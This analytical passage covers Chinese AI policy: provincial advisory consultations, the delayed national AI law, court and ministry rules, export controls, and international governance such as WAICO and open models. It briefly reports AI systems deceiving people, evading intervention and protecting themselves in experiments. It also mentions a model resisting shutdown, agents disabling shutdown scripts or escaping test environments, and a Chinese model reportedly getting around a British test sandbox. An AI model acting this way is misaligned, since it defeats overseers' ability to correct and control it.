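Zheng's home province of Shaanxi published a much fuller record of a consultation on AI in May 2026. The provincial CPPCC had asked how Shaanxi should carry out AI Plus. A Shaanxi newspaper printed the members' speeches and the answers from six departments: science, planning, industry, culture and tourism, data, and education.

Some of the answers respond to a specific complaint. The CPPCC's economic committee had found that less than 30 percent of the province's public data was open, compared with 65 to 85 percent in Zhejiang, Guangdong, Shanghai and Jiangsu. Li Wei, deputy head of the data bureau, replied that a province-wide system for government data would be finished by the end of the year and that his bureau was drafting a plan for high-quality datasets. He set no target for the share of open data.

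Liu Bo, a deputy head of the industry department, gave the most figures. By 2030 his department wanted 10 large models for key industries, 100 AI agents for industrial work and 20 industrial datasets. It was also preparing a scheme to give small companies cheaper computing power. Members had asked for this, but Liu attributed the scheme to an instruction from the national industry ministry, which the department had to follow whether or not members had asked.

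The data bureau gave a narrower answer on safety. Li Zhen, a CPPCC member who works in the education department, had asked for compulsory safety assessments of AI in areas such as energy control systems and city management, and for a way for people to take over traffic, security and government systems in an emergency. The bureau replied by describing guidance for the government's own large models and a revised design for government cloud computing. These measures could make government systems more secure, but they do not provide for the emergency takeover he requested.

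The most detailed request about agents came in writing from the provincial branch of the Revolutionary Committee of the Chinese Kuomintang, one of the eight smaller parties. It wanted to solve a problem that it described as nobody taking responsibility when an agent causes damage and victims having nowhere to claim compensation. The same newspaper printed its proposals on 15 May:

- The law or government policy should set out the liability of everyone involved, and companies should have to disclose flaws and recall faulty agents.
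- A specialised body should settle disputes quickly, and victims with small losses might receive compensation before anyone has settled who is at fault.
- Agents should have as few permissions as possible, with dangerous ones switched off by default and a record of everything the agent does.
- The province should keep a register of approved plug-ins, and companies should have to meet safety requirements before they receive industrial subsidies.

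None of the six departments' printed answers deals with liability for agents, but officials may still have considered the idea. The printed answers accompanied the speeches from the meeting, whereas the branch sent its proposals in writing, and a department could have replied privately. A province may also have little room to decide who is liable, because national law sets the basic rules on civil liability.

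### Zhang Fan and the manufacturing plan

The best-documented case of an adviser's request preceding a national AI policy is that of Zhang Fan, an NPC deputy and vice-president of China Electrical Equipment Group. At the March 2025 session he submitted a suggestion on combining AI with manufacturing. According to People's Daily Online's *NPC deputy advocates for deeper AI-manufacturing integration*, he asked for faster AI plans for industries such as electrical equipment, joint innovation centres, coordinated work on models for each industry, better industrial data, and more people trained in both AI and engineering. He worried that companies were rushing to build similar models of uneven quality. He also warned that a mistake a phone user could easily check might have terrible results on a production line.

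The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other departments then sought Zhang's views through site visits, symposiums and consultations. In January 2026, eight departments issued a plan for AI in manufacturing, with measures on industry models, data, key industries and training. People's Daily Online introduces this account by remarking that good suggestions had helped advance the work, but it does not quite claim that Zhang's suggestion led to the plan.

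A convincing case that advice influenced a policy would have to meet three conditions. The advice should come before officials have settled on the policy. The policy should contain something distinctive from the advice, such as an unusual mechanism, number or phrase. There should be no other good explanation for the match, such as an earlier plan or a leader's instruction.

Zhang does fairly well on timing, since he made his suggestion about ten months before the plan and five months before the State Council's detailed instructions on AI Plus. But the policy behind the plan predated his suggestion. AI Plus had been in the government's work report since 2024, and Zhang himself acknowledged that guiding policies on AI in manufacturing already existed. CPPCC members had recommended large models for particular industries in April 2024, and the industry ministry had wanted AI in at least ten manufacturing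 companies as early as 2023.

His requests are also too common to trace, since almost anyone who studied AI in Chinese factories would ask for better data, more trained people and less duplication. The plan's general targets for 2027 include putting three to five general-purpose large models to serious use in manufacturing, building 100 industrial datasets and promoting 500 typical applications. The published account of his suggestion contains none of these figures. A special programme for electrical equipment would be better evidence of his influence, because fewer people would have asked for it.

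Instructions from higher authorities are also a strong rival explanation for the plan. Its opening paragraph states that its purpose is to implement the State Council's instructions on AI Plus. China Electronics News reported in January 2026 that the ministry similarly traced a related plan, on AI and the industrial internet, to Xi's instructions, the Party's recommendations for the five-year plan, the annual economic conference and the State Council. Chinese ministries customarily cite higher authorities in such explanations, so the lack of any mention of deputies and CPPCC members is only weak evidence that they made no difference.

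The eight departments would probably have written a plan like this without Zhang, though he may have improved parts of it. Officials who visit factories with someone who knows the industry can learn which data are missing or which targets are unrealistic. This kind of influence is useful and probably quite common, but it would be almost impossible to detect in the final text.

The CPPCC itself claims less influence over AI policy than over policy on some other subjects. Its report on the proposals made since the March 2025 session, which People's Daily printed, says that departments incorporated proposals on school bullying when they revised the relevant laws. It also names a policy document that reflects proposals on extending the carbon market to more industries. It says only that proposals on AI, which it groups with those on biomanufacturing and nuclear technology, provided "important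 reference" for developing new industries. The CPPCC has every reason to advertise its successes, so it apparently had no AI policy that it wanted to claim.

### The scientists' words in the Five-Year Plan

Qian makes the more ambitious argument that the sentences on AI in the 15th Five-Year Plan closely follow the way Chinese scientists had been describing the path to AGI. She gives two examples. The plan encourages "swarm intelligence" (群体智能), a term that Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua used in a 2025 speech on AGI to describe groups of agents working together. It also calls for general-purpose and industry-specific models to develop side by side, which she compares with Zhou Bowen's 2024 idea that general and expert abilities should merge.

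Both men spoke before the plan appeared, but the government had used the same ideas before either speech. Swarm intelligence was one of the main research subjects in the State Council's 2017 AI plan, and Shanghai's industry commission included it in a call for projects in April 2025. In 2023, the industry ministry asked for general-purpose and industry-specific models that would work together in public services. Zhou's idea also differs slightly from the later plan, because he expects the two kinds of ability to merge in a single system, whereas the plan lists two kinds of model for companies to develop.

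The match is better evidence that scientists and planners share a vocabulary. A shared vocabulary would not be surprising, since many of the scientists run state-backed laboratories, apply for state grants and read the same documents as the planners. Some of the government's terms probably came from scientists, perhaps ten or more years ago, but that would not show that Zhang Yaqin or Zhou changed the 2026 plan.

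Zhu is at least as likely a source for the plan's brief clause on exploring ways to reach AGI. In March 2024, two years before the plan, he told journalists at the CPPCC that he hoped for a path to general AI that suited China's conditions. However, "explore" and "path" are among the most common words in Chinese planning, and the Politburo had already called for attention to general AI in 2023. The clause also includes none of the distinctive features of Zhu's approach, such as giving machines values of their own or needing less data.

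Advice could have reached the plan's drafters out of public view. The CPPCC passed on recommendations for the plan from members' 2025 proposals, and more than 20 became the subject of separate articles. The Committee on Proposals did not give their topics in its overview of the year. If one dealt with AGI and its wording was close to the plan's, it would be far better evidence that advice reached the drafters than a conference speech is.

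### When members repeat existing policy

Advice can also match policy because the advisers are following the policy. The CPPCC encourages this by briefing members on matters that concern the government and publishing suggested subjects for proposals. In its March 2026 report, it told members to base that year's proposals on the goals of the new five-year plan. A proposal that follows these instructions will resemble official policy, so a ministry can truthfully reply that it agrees.

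Shared wording sometimes shows clearly that ideas have passed from the leadership down to officials and advisory bodies. In his April 2025 speech, Xi said that AI should lead a change in how scientists do research and speed up breakthroughs in every field. A year later, the head of Shaanxi's science department repeated that sentence word for word in his answer to the province's CPPCC. The published conclusions of the Shaanxi meeting also repeated Xi's wording on a home-grown system of AI hardware and software. In July 2026, national CPPCC members asked for regular risk monitoring and early warnings about AI, which Xi had ordered 15 months earlier.

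Advice that borrows the leadership's phrases can still be useful. A member who wants a ministry to open its data or pay for safety tests has a better chance if the request appears to carry out the leadership's wishes. Members can also report that a policy is failing, as the economic committee did with Shaanxi's public data. Repeating an order can help when nobody has carried it out. Xi's readout did not put any ministry in charge of the warning system, so members could reasonably keep asking who would build it.

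The Party's drafting process makes the order of events harder to establish. Officials often consult scientists and companies for months before they publish a plan, so an adviser they consult may know roughly what it will contain. If he then makes a similar proposal in public, he will appear to have predicted or inspired the policy. He may have inspired it in private, or he may only have learned what was coming.

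The same problem will affect proposals on AGI from now on. Until March 2026, no five-year plan had called for the state to look for a route to AGI. Now that one does, a member who requests this can quote the plan, and a ministry can mark the request "adopted" without doing anything new. Requests for things the plan's AGI clause leaves out, such as a budget, a deadline, a responsible ministry or a safety condition, would be much easier to trace if the government later granted them.

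## Calls for an AI law and what became of them

A national AI law would be the most direct way for China to turn advice about loss of control into legal duties for companies. NPC deputies and law professors have asked for one, and ministers have promised to work on it. At the start of December 2026, China had no such law, and the government had not published a draft.

### How a request becomes a law

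When NPC deputies submit a bill, the presidium, which runs the annual session, sends it to the special committee for the subject. The committee consults ministries and the deputies who signed the bill, then reports to the NPC Standing Committee later in the year. Most of these bills are in effect requests to add a subject to the legislature's programme.

A report that the NPC Standing Committee approved in October 2023 shows how deputies' bills are handled. The committee for supervisory and judicial affairs had received 37 bills, 17 of which asked for a law on public-interest lawsuits brought by prosecutors. It contacted deputies by telephone, on WeChat and in person, and went through the bills one by one at a meeting in September. It most often answered that the work was already planned, since 32 of the bills concerned eight laws on the legislature's five-year or annual programme.

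Those eight projects have had different outcomes. A law on legal education is in force. The prosecutors' law was still awaiting further readings in the spring of 2026. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that revisions to the road traffic law, including a chapter on autonomous vehicles, reached the Standing Committee only in August 2026. Robin Li of Baidu had asked for changes of this kind while he was a CPPCC member.

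Once a project is on the programme, a ministry or an NPC committee writes the draft. The Standing Committee usually reads it three times, publishes it for comment between readings, and votes. It must also ask the Party centre for instructions on major legislative questions.

Two annual plans show how far a proposed law has progressed. The State Council, China's cabinet, lists the legislation it intends to draft, and the Standing Committee of the national legislature lists the bills it expects to review. A law drafted by ministries would normally need to appear in both plans.

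### From a draft law to "comprehensive legislation"

The State Council added an AI law to its plan in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. DigiChina noted at the time that the State Council had announced it quietly. The wording has changed several times since.

| Date | Document or speaker | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | State Council plan | Prepare to submit a draft AI law to the legislature |
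| 2024 | State Council plan | The same |
| March 2025 | NPC Standing Committee work report | More research on legislation for AI, the digital economy and big data |
| May 2025 | State Council plan | Advance legislative work on the healthy development of AI |
| March 2026 | NPC Standing Committee work report | More research on AI legislation |
| May 2026 | State Council plan | Speed up comprehensive AI legislation |
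| May 2026 | NPC Standing Committee plan | Research and drafting, with a reading if circumstances allow |
| November 2026 | NDRC official | Speed up "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation |

In 2025, the State Council stopped naming a draft AI law and referred instead to "legislative work", which could mean amendments to other laws, cabinet regulations or further study rather than a single law. Perhaps the ministries could not agree on a text, or the leadership had decided that spreading AI through the economy mattered more.

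In 2026 the cabinet moved partway back toward an AI law. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reports that in its new plan the cabinet promises comprehensive legislation, along with better rules on data, computing power, algorithms and major uses of AI. "Comprehensive" suggests one broad statute, but the plan again doesn't name a draft.

The legislature has been more cautious. *Lawmakers to focus on AI, other emerging fields* (Cao, 2025) reported that it had promised more research that year, and Global Times (2026) reported much the same promise a year later. Xu Anbiao, a member of the Standing Committee, told Global Times that AI legislation was a problem for the whole world and had to balance regulation with support for the technology.

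The NPC Standing Committee's legislative plan for 2026 puts AI in the last of its three lists, which covers preparatory projects. The first list has 15 bills that were to continue through their readings, and the second has 19 that were due for a first reading. The third list names 22 laws, such as the Telecommunications Law, and ends with four subjects without a named law: AI, taxation and public finance, support for agriculture, and online violence.

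One of the neighbouring items on the list, a law on cyberbullying, has moved faster. The internet regulator published a draft on 29 July that also covers abuse carried out with AI, according to AsiaOne's *China releases draft cyberbullying law covering AI-enabled abuse* (2026). Cyberbullying is a much narrower subject, and the ministries have fewer competing interests in it, but the comparison still suggests that the AI law's place on the list is not the only reason for its delay.

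A law on the preparatory list can still progress quickly. The Lawyers Law was on the same list in the spring, and the Standing Committee was reading an amendment to it by August. That month the Committee also gave a second reading to revisions of the National Defence Mobilisation Law, which the plan does not name. The plan allows such additions when the Party leadership wants them, so the lists would not prevent quick progress on an AI law if the Politburo decided it was urgent.

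Officials' wording on an AI law became slightly more definite during 2026. In March the justice minister, He Rong, promised faster research on AI legislation, according to Xinhua's *Minister* (2026). Her deputy Wu Zeng later spoke of speeding up both research and progress on a comprehensive law, Huanqiu reported. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC left out the word "research", saying that the government would speed up foundational legislation and build the main supports of a wider legal system for AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

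This may mean that serious drafting has begun, but officials from different ministries don't always choose their verbs that carefully. Wang gave no date. The current NPC's term ends in March 2028, so a law would probably need to reach the Standing Committee during 2027 to go through three readings before then.

### The scholars' drafts

Legal scholars have drafted several complete AI laws. None has official status, and officials may borrow from them or ignore them. They are useful mainly for the detail that the government's plans leave out.

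A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state academy whose scholars often advise on legislation, released the first version of its model law in August 2023. DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) gives the text in English. The draft would require a government permit for AI activities on a "negative list" and only registration for all others. A new national AI office would draw up the list and supervise the industry.

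The draft also gives extra duties to developers of foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products. These developers would have to set up a supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders. In 2024 the group published version 2.0, which eased the liability of people who give away open-source code.

A separate group of law professors, including Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, published a draft in March 2024. The draft's strictest duties apply to "critical AI" (关键人工智能), which covers AI in critical infrastructure, AI with a major effect on people's rights, and foundation models above a certain level of computing power, size or use.

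Under the CASS draft, the regulator could require a permit before anyone developed a powerful new model, if the negative list covered it. Under the professors' draft, the developer would face heavier duties once the model counted as critical. A permit is the stronger tool against loss of control, because officials can refuse it before the system exists. But its strength depends on what the regulator puts on the list, and a regulator that also has to promote the industry might keep the list short.

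Neither approach requires officials to decide what AGI is. They could set a threshold for computing power and adjust it later. That seems sensible, since the meaning of 通用人工智能 varies across Chinese documents, and a company could avoid a duty that applied only to "AGI" by calling its product something else. But a more efficient model might be dangerous while staying below the threshold.

A newer draft from Zhejiang University shows how the debate has moved towards the burden on companies. According to Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (2026), scholars said the draft, released in October 2026, protects users' rights while responding to business complaints about duplicate compliance work, too many procedures before a product launch, and heavy costs for small firms.

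### One law or many rules

Support for faster AI legislation was the mainstream view among scholars in 2024, according to the editors' introduction to *人工智能法:必要性与可行性*, a set of short essays by Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues (2024). The introduction added that scholars still disagreed widely about the law's aims, structure and particular rules.

The best argument for a single law is that it would outrank the current rules, so courts could use it to settle more questions. China's main rules for generative AI are interim measures that seven departments issued in 2023. They require companies to respect intellectual property when training models. But in Procuratorial Daily's *破解AI治理难题,立法该如何发力?* (2026), the lawyer Zeng Lin explains that courts can use the measures only to help decide how much care a company should have taken. A law passed by the legislature could also settle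 who owns a copyright and whether someone has infringed it, which the measures cannot.

Responsibility is also difficult to assign. Yajin Zhou of the Chinese University of Hong Kong said in People's Daily's *Global AI Governance* (2026) that early AI rules placed most duties on the company that supplied the model. A typical product may now involve a model developer, a tool maker, an application company and a cloud provider. If an agent built this way causes damage, separate rules from different ministries may let each company blame the others.

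Zhou warned that legal categories such as "model provider" and "deployer" could soon be out of date, which is also a reason to wait. A statute is harder to change than a ministry's interim measures, so a mistake in its definitions would last longer.

Li Yan, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, wrote in the same article that rules that come too early may hold back useful technology, while rules that come late may fail to control risks that have already spread. Philosophers of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who wrote about it in 1980.

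The dilemma is a good reason to be patient with problems such as misleading advertisements, which officials can correct after they see how people use a product. It is a much weaker reason to be patient with loss of control, where the damage might be permanent. A cautious legislature could therefore leave most AI uses to flexible rules and still pass a short law on dangerous models.

Supporters of an AI law can point to South Korea and Vietnam, whose broad AI laws took effect in early 2026. A Chinese law might also give other governments a model to copy, which would be hard to do with scattered ministry rules. But by early 2026 the European Union, which has the best-known comprehensive law, was trying to simplify parts of it and reduce the cost to companies. Chinese officials who want to wait can reasonably say they are learning from Europe's trouble.

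They can also point out that existing laws already work in many cases. In 2025, without an AI law, police penalised a training-data supplier for processing facial images without the required privacy assessment. The law firm Chang Tsi & Partners wrote in *China's First Judicial Rules On AI Disputes* on 1 December 2026 that there was still no consensus on whether China needed a dedicated statute.

Some participants favor a middle course. Procuratorial Daily reports that scholars roughly agree that China should not expect one law to cover everything, but should not let the technology develop without rules either. In March 2026, Li Shiliang, an NPC deputy who heads the Sichuan lawyers' association, suggested that the legislature advance AI legislation "steadily" while gathering experience. He also wants AI developers to bear more legal responsibility. A framework law that set basic duties and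 left the details to regulators would fit this view, though it would also let ministries postpone the hardest decisions again.

### What officials did instead

The legislature's one direct step was to add AI to the existing Cybersecurity Law, which it amended in October 2025. The changes took effect on 1 January 2026. Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025) describes the AI provision as it stood at the second reading. The state would support basic research, key technologies such as algorithms, and AI infrastructure. It would also improve ethical standards, monitor risks more closely and strengthen safety regulation.

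This gives regulators a firmer legal basis for later rules. The provision assigns tasks to the state but places no specific duty on companies that train powerful models. It also does not specify when monitoring should lead to a restriction.

Ministries have written the rules that affect companies most directly. Since September 2025, providers have had to put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden labels in the files. Procuratorial Daily reports that the labels helped investigators in one cross-border fake-news case trace responsibility in 12 hours, down from an average of 72. One case is little evidence of how well the system works, and the newspaper adds that a lot of AI content still has no label.

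The rules on human-like interaction services, in force since July 2026, deal with chatbots that imitate a friend, partner or relative. The Cyberspace Administration's draft of December 2025 required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours, and to have a person take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide. These duties address a harm close to the one that Yang Qingfeng and colleagues at Fudan described in the Gavalas case. The draft shows that Chinese regulators can write quite specific duties when they know what they want to prevent.

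The Supreme People's Court filled some of the remaining gaps on 7 September 2026, when it issued 24 articles on how judges should handle AI disputes. According to Chang Tsi & Partners, the articles apply existing laws to new facts and create no new rights or forms of liability. A person who sues over damage done by AI must normally show that someone was at fault. Judges are to consider how autonomous the system was, which risks its makers could foresee, what precautions they took, and how far the user could control it.

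Product liability covers robots and self-driving vehicles because they have a physical form, but it doesn't cover software agents. The shopkeeper whose agent refunded every customer would therefore probably have to show that the agent's developer or provider had been careless. One of the smaller parties in Shaanxi had asked for clear liability rules on agents, which this partly provides, but the party also suggested early compensation for small losses, which this doesn't provide.

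Under fault liability, it is easier to hold a developer responsible for agent behaviour it could have foreseen than for behaviour nobody expected. Liability is therefore weakest in the cases where loss of control would be most worrying. The court's approach gives companies less reason to look for new dangers than to guard against known ones.

In another draft, from November 2026, the National Data Administration proposed 12 measures on data for AI. One would let an AI company cite its compliance with the law and its reasonable precautions as grounds for reducing or removing its liability, according to the Hong Kong financial news service etnet (2026). Companies would have a better reason to take precautions if they knew in advance which ones counted as reasonable.

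Cities and provinces are writing AI regulations too. Outlook magazine's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) called local laws useful trials that could prepare the way for more forward-looking national rules on AI safety. China has long tested policies locally first. This approach is less suited to frontier models, because a company could move its training to another province, and a dangerous system would not stay in the province where it was built.

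### Binding rules on loss of control or AGI

None of these measures requires a company to keep a highly capable model under human control throughout its development and use. The labelling rules cover content, the chatbot rules cover users' welfare, and the court's articles cover damage that has already happened. The amended Cybersecurity Law comes closest, since its broad term "risk monitoring" could include loss of control, but it doesn't mention loss of control or AGI. TC260's safety framework covers loss of control in detail, but it is voluntary.

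The closest thing to a binding rule for the most capable models is a proposed export restriction. In October 2026, the commerce ministry proposed restricting exports of core technology from models that were trained on "important data" and either had at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) or ranked among the world's top ten. A ministry spokesperson said one aim was to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

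The list of technologies was a draft, but the announcement's registration requirement applied immediately. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that exporters had to register any transfer of the listed technologies before making it, including transfers already under way. No earlier revision of the export catalogue had come with an interim requirement like this.

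The commerce ministry's proposal shows that Chinese officials are willing to write a numerical threshold for advanced models into a rule, but the rule would mostly control who receives the technology. A laboratory in Beijing could train a model with 5 trillion parameters and use it inside China without triggering the export rule, even if the model had resisted shutdown in tests. A domestic safety rule could use the same threshold but impose a different duty, such as outside testing before release.

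Such a duty might come from the measures Wang Ruomeng outlined in his November briefing. He promised safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, and said developers and operators should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. To soften the effect on companies, the government would offer transition periods, guidance and regulatory sandboxes for particular industries, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026). It would also review the rules regularly and revise outdated ones.

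The South Korean broadcaster SBS (2026) interpreted the plan as a response to worldwide worries about losing control of AI. This is plausible because the briefing followed a summer of incidents involving American models. But Wang also talked about jobs, open development and lighter burdens on business, so loss of control was at most one of several reasons for the plan.

Disclosure would be a useful first step. Regulators would learn about failures that companies might prefer to keep private if the eventual law defined "incident" to include an agent escaping a test environment or disabling its own shutdown script. A law that covered only data leaks and service failures would not require a laboratory to report either event.

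## Arguments about international governance

Even a strict Chinese AI law would bind only the companies and people that Beijing can punish. An AI agent trained in California could break into the computers of a hospital in Chengdu, and once a company in Hangzhou releases a model, people anywhere can download it. Chinese advisers who write about this problem largely agree that countries should make the rules through the United Nations, with developing countries taking part as equals, and that the leaders in AI should share their technology openly.

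Xi says the same things, but several advisers have defended the position at some length.

### AI as an international public good

The fullest defence is *Leading Global AI Governance by Expanding the Supply of International Public Goods* (Xue and Chen, 2026), which People's Daily printed on its theory page on 20 August. Xue Lan, the first chair of the national expert committee on AI governance, also sits on the international advisory board of Fudan's governance centre. Chen Ying works at a Chinese Academy of Social Sciences centre that studies Xi's political thought.

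Xue and Chen say that China supplies four kinds of public good: ways of governing AI, open-source models, international institutions and training.

They write that only a handful of countries can build a leading large model from scratch, and that most of this work happens in China and the United States. Other countries risk becoming suppliers of raw data while a few rich ones collect the gains. They cite the International Monetary Fund's AI readiness index, which in April 2024 stood at 0.68 for developed countries, 0.46 for emerging markets and 0.32 for low-income countries. With an open model, a country that cannot build a leading model itself can adapt existing technology to its own needs.

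That is a real benefit, but the poorest countries seem to need other things before models. Xue and Chen's own figures put internet penetration in the least developed countries at only 35 percent. The open model they single out, Moonshot's Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs many expensive processors to run. A free copy is therefore most useful to organisations that already have computing power, many of them in rich countries.

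They also argue that a country's lead in technology should not give it a lasting right to write the rules. This seems fair, because people in a country without an AI industry can still lose work to AI or suffer cyberattacks that use it, but the argument doesn't settle what the rules should contain.

Xue and Chen warn directly about loss of control. They write that in experiments, mostly simulations, AI systems have deceived people, evaded intervention and protected themselves. They add that the consequences could be severe if a system's goals departed from human intentions and nobody stepped in, and conclude that every country should treat safe and controllable AI as a public good.

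They use the phrase for both AI itself and AI safety. Research on keeping AI under control can help every country at once. But criminals can also use a powerful model that is available to everyone, and whether sharing it does more good than harm depends on the model.

Gong Ke, a former president of the World Federation of Engineering Organizations who now runs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, defends the position by pointing to how many countries support it. In July 2026 he told Lin and Chen of Global Times that China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative drew on suggestions from other countries, international organisations, companies and scholars. He added that all 193 UN members had endorsed its central principle, that AI should serve sustainable development, in a General Assembly resolution in March 2024. The United States led that resolution. In July 2024 China led another, on helping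 countries build their AI capacity, which over 140 countries supported. The votes show that both governments can win broad approval for general principles, but neither resolution is binding or limits what a developer may build.

### Xi's four questions

In his first keynote at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, on 17 July 2026, Xi asked four questions: how people should get along with thinking machines, how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can keep up with the ethical problems that technology creates, and how everyone can benefit from AI while the gap between countries widens. Gong told Lin and Chen that Xi answered these questions with his four "observations": to keep innovation open, to make AI secure and controllable, to respect different civilisations, and to improve global governance together.

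In the passage on security, Xi called AI "a trustworthy tool for humanity". He wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response, and he said AI must remain under human control. He had asked for most of this at the Politburo's study session in April 2025, so little in the speech was new to officials, but he was now saying it to foreign governments. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of reports for Asia Society, quotes a leading AI safety researcher at the conference who joked that Xi's safety remarks "could have been written by me".

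The same collection gives a less encouraging account of what happens outside speeches. People close to Chinese regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice means security and control of information, and he found that most leading laboratories treat it as complying with the rules. He thought Beijing would give little support to proposals about losing control of AI, and that cooperation against hackers and makers of biological or chemical weapons had better prospects.

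Advisers have quoted the speech heavily since. Xue and Chen open each of their article's four parts with a passage from it. None of those passages mentions AGI, though the phrase "thinking machines" comes fairly close. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) begins with the four questions and soon turns to Chinese patents, chip companies, factories and a new "robot phone". On security, it quotes Zhu Xufeng, dean of Tsinghua's school of public policy, about the safety of content and data. It also mentions a Shanghai report on how 38 Chinese and foreign models answered 313 high-risk science questions, a subject closer to the dangers that worry safety researchers.

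Almost any article about AI can apparently open with a question about living with thinking machines. The speech is more useful to an adviser who wants a ministry to fund research on controlling advanced AI, because the adviser can now quote Xi in support.

### What the Action Plan and WAICO commit anyone to

China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan at the 2025 conference. The plan's 13 points call on governments, companies and others to build computing infrastructure, share data, agree on standards, assess risks and support the UN's new scientific panel and dialogue on AI. The plan has no signatories, budget or deadlines, and it doesn't bind anyone, including China.

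The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed at the same conference, has gone further. According to Graylin and colleagues, 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, with foreign minister Wang Yi signing for China and UN secretary-general António Guterres attending. WAICO has its headquarters in Shanghai. Its reported members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, but no major Western democracy.

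WAICO has a signed agreement but is not yet a working organisation. In late August Xue and Chen still wrote of "promoting the establishment" of WAICO, and Graylin listed its first substantive work programme among developments to watch for. Its known agenda covers training, computing power and data for developing countries. Nothing in these accounts suggests that members have agreed to limit or inspect advanced AI systems.

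The firmest promises came from China alone. Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, and China plans AI cooperation centres with six groupings, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. If China spread the places evenly across 130 countries, each would get about eight a year, which might be enough to train a regulator's technical staff but not to create an AI industry.

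WAICO also poses a problem for advisers who say the UN should be at the centre, because it is not a UN body. Xue and Chen reply that it follows the UN Charter and turns scattered goodwill into lasting arrangements, and Gong describes it as a response to requests from developing countries. Some foreign critics think China wants to set standards through WAICO before the UN agrees on anything binding. Graylin agrees with them about China's intentions but finds that WAICO's programme closely matches Guterres's proposed fund for skills, data and affordable computing. He recommends that Western governments take part as observers.

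The Chinese reply works well for training programmes, which can start with whichever countries are willing, but less well for safety rules. A standard that 29 other countries had agreed on would not apply to laboratories in the United States, which include several of the most capable in the world.

The UN has the members that WAICO lacks, but it is slow. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, more than two years after the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. China published two editions of its own safety framework in that time. Many governments also have priorities other than safety. Of the more than 1,500 submissions to the dialogue, most of those from non-government groups ranked safety first, according to Graylin and colleagues, while governments put capacity-building first. Even if the UN speeds up, a process that gives every government an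 equal voice may therefore spend most of its time on access to AI.

Xue and Chen accept that coordination is getting harder, since many bodies overlap and countries differ in wealth and outlook. They respond that AI risks cross borders, so no country can deal with them alone. This is a good reason for every country to take part eventually, but a weaker one for the two countries with the most advanced systems to wait for all the others before agreeing on anything.

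Several people at the Shanghai conference told Graylin, without being asked, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and perhaps linked to the UN. A technical body like the IAEA could start with a few countries and add others, though inspectors would find it harder to locate a trained model than a uranium plant.

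### Open models and the problem of recall

Sharing technology openly has produced the clearest results so far of any part of the Chinese position. Xue and Chen report that people have downloaded Chinese open-source models more than 10 billion times. There are fewer users than downloads, since one developer's software may fetch the same model many times, but the models are plainly popular. On 2 December 2026, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning again said that China promotes open-source innovation and access to technology, according to Anews' *China vows deeper global economic integration, common development* (2026).

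Nobody can recall an open model once its weights are published. If a company finds a dangerous flaw in a model that runs only on its own computers, it can repair the model or switch it off. After the weights are published, other people can keep using the flawed version, and someone with modest skill can retrain it to ignore its safeguards. Xue and Chen presented Kimi K3, an open model, as a Chinese achievement in the same month that it got around a British test sandbox. If it had done serious harm, Moonshot could not have withdrawn every copy.

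Xue and Chen come close to this objection elsewhere in their article, when they warn that if many applications depend on similar underlying models, one weakness could make them all fail together. The warning fits an open model that developers around the world have built on, but Xue and Chen don't apply it to open models or say what should happen if one proves dangerous.

The best reply from supporters of open models is probably that if only a few American companies controlled the most capable models, those companies and their government could decide which countries had access, and many developing countries would have no alternative. That is a serious drawback of closed models. But it supports releasing models that are useful and reasonably safe, which covers most of what a hospital or a small company needs, rather than releasing every model, however capable, without testing it first.

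Chinese laboratories also have commercial reasons to release models. They earn little from text services at home, and Graylin and colleagues report that foreign customers provide a growing share of the laboratories' revenue. DeepSeek, which is now partly state-owned, intends to keep publishing its weights, while Alibaba has kept some models closed for business reasons.

Officials may be less committed to openness than the speeches suggest. In July, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that the authorities were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, though laboratory leaders told Graylin they had felt no pressure to close theirs. He offers three explanations: officials hadn't told the laboratories, disagreed among themselves, or had narrower limits in mind. The commerce ministry's October draft of export controls best fits the third explanation, because it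 would restrict some advanced technology but exempt anything developers had already made public. If that exemption survives, a company could avoid the controls by publishing its model, which can't be undone.

### The dialogue with the United States

An agreement between two rivals about their most capable systems is the hardest case to reconcile with the Chinese position, because such an agreement would involve no UN body and exclude developing countries.

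China's commerce ministry said on 24 September 2026 that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI during a round of trade and economic consultations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). CCTV News reported that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the dialogue. Xi was in Washington that week for a state visit, and afterwards both governments announced that the talks would continue, in accounts that mostly agree.

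| Subject | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | China–US AI Dialogue | US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue |
| What to call the technology | "AI" throughout | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Incidents | A communication channel for AI-related incidents | A channel to help calm serious incidents |
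| Next exchange | In November | By November |

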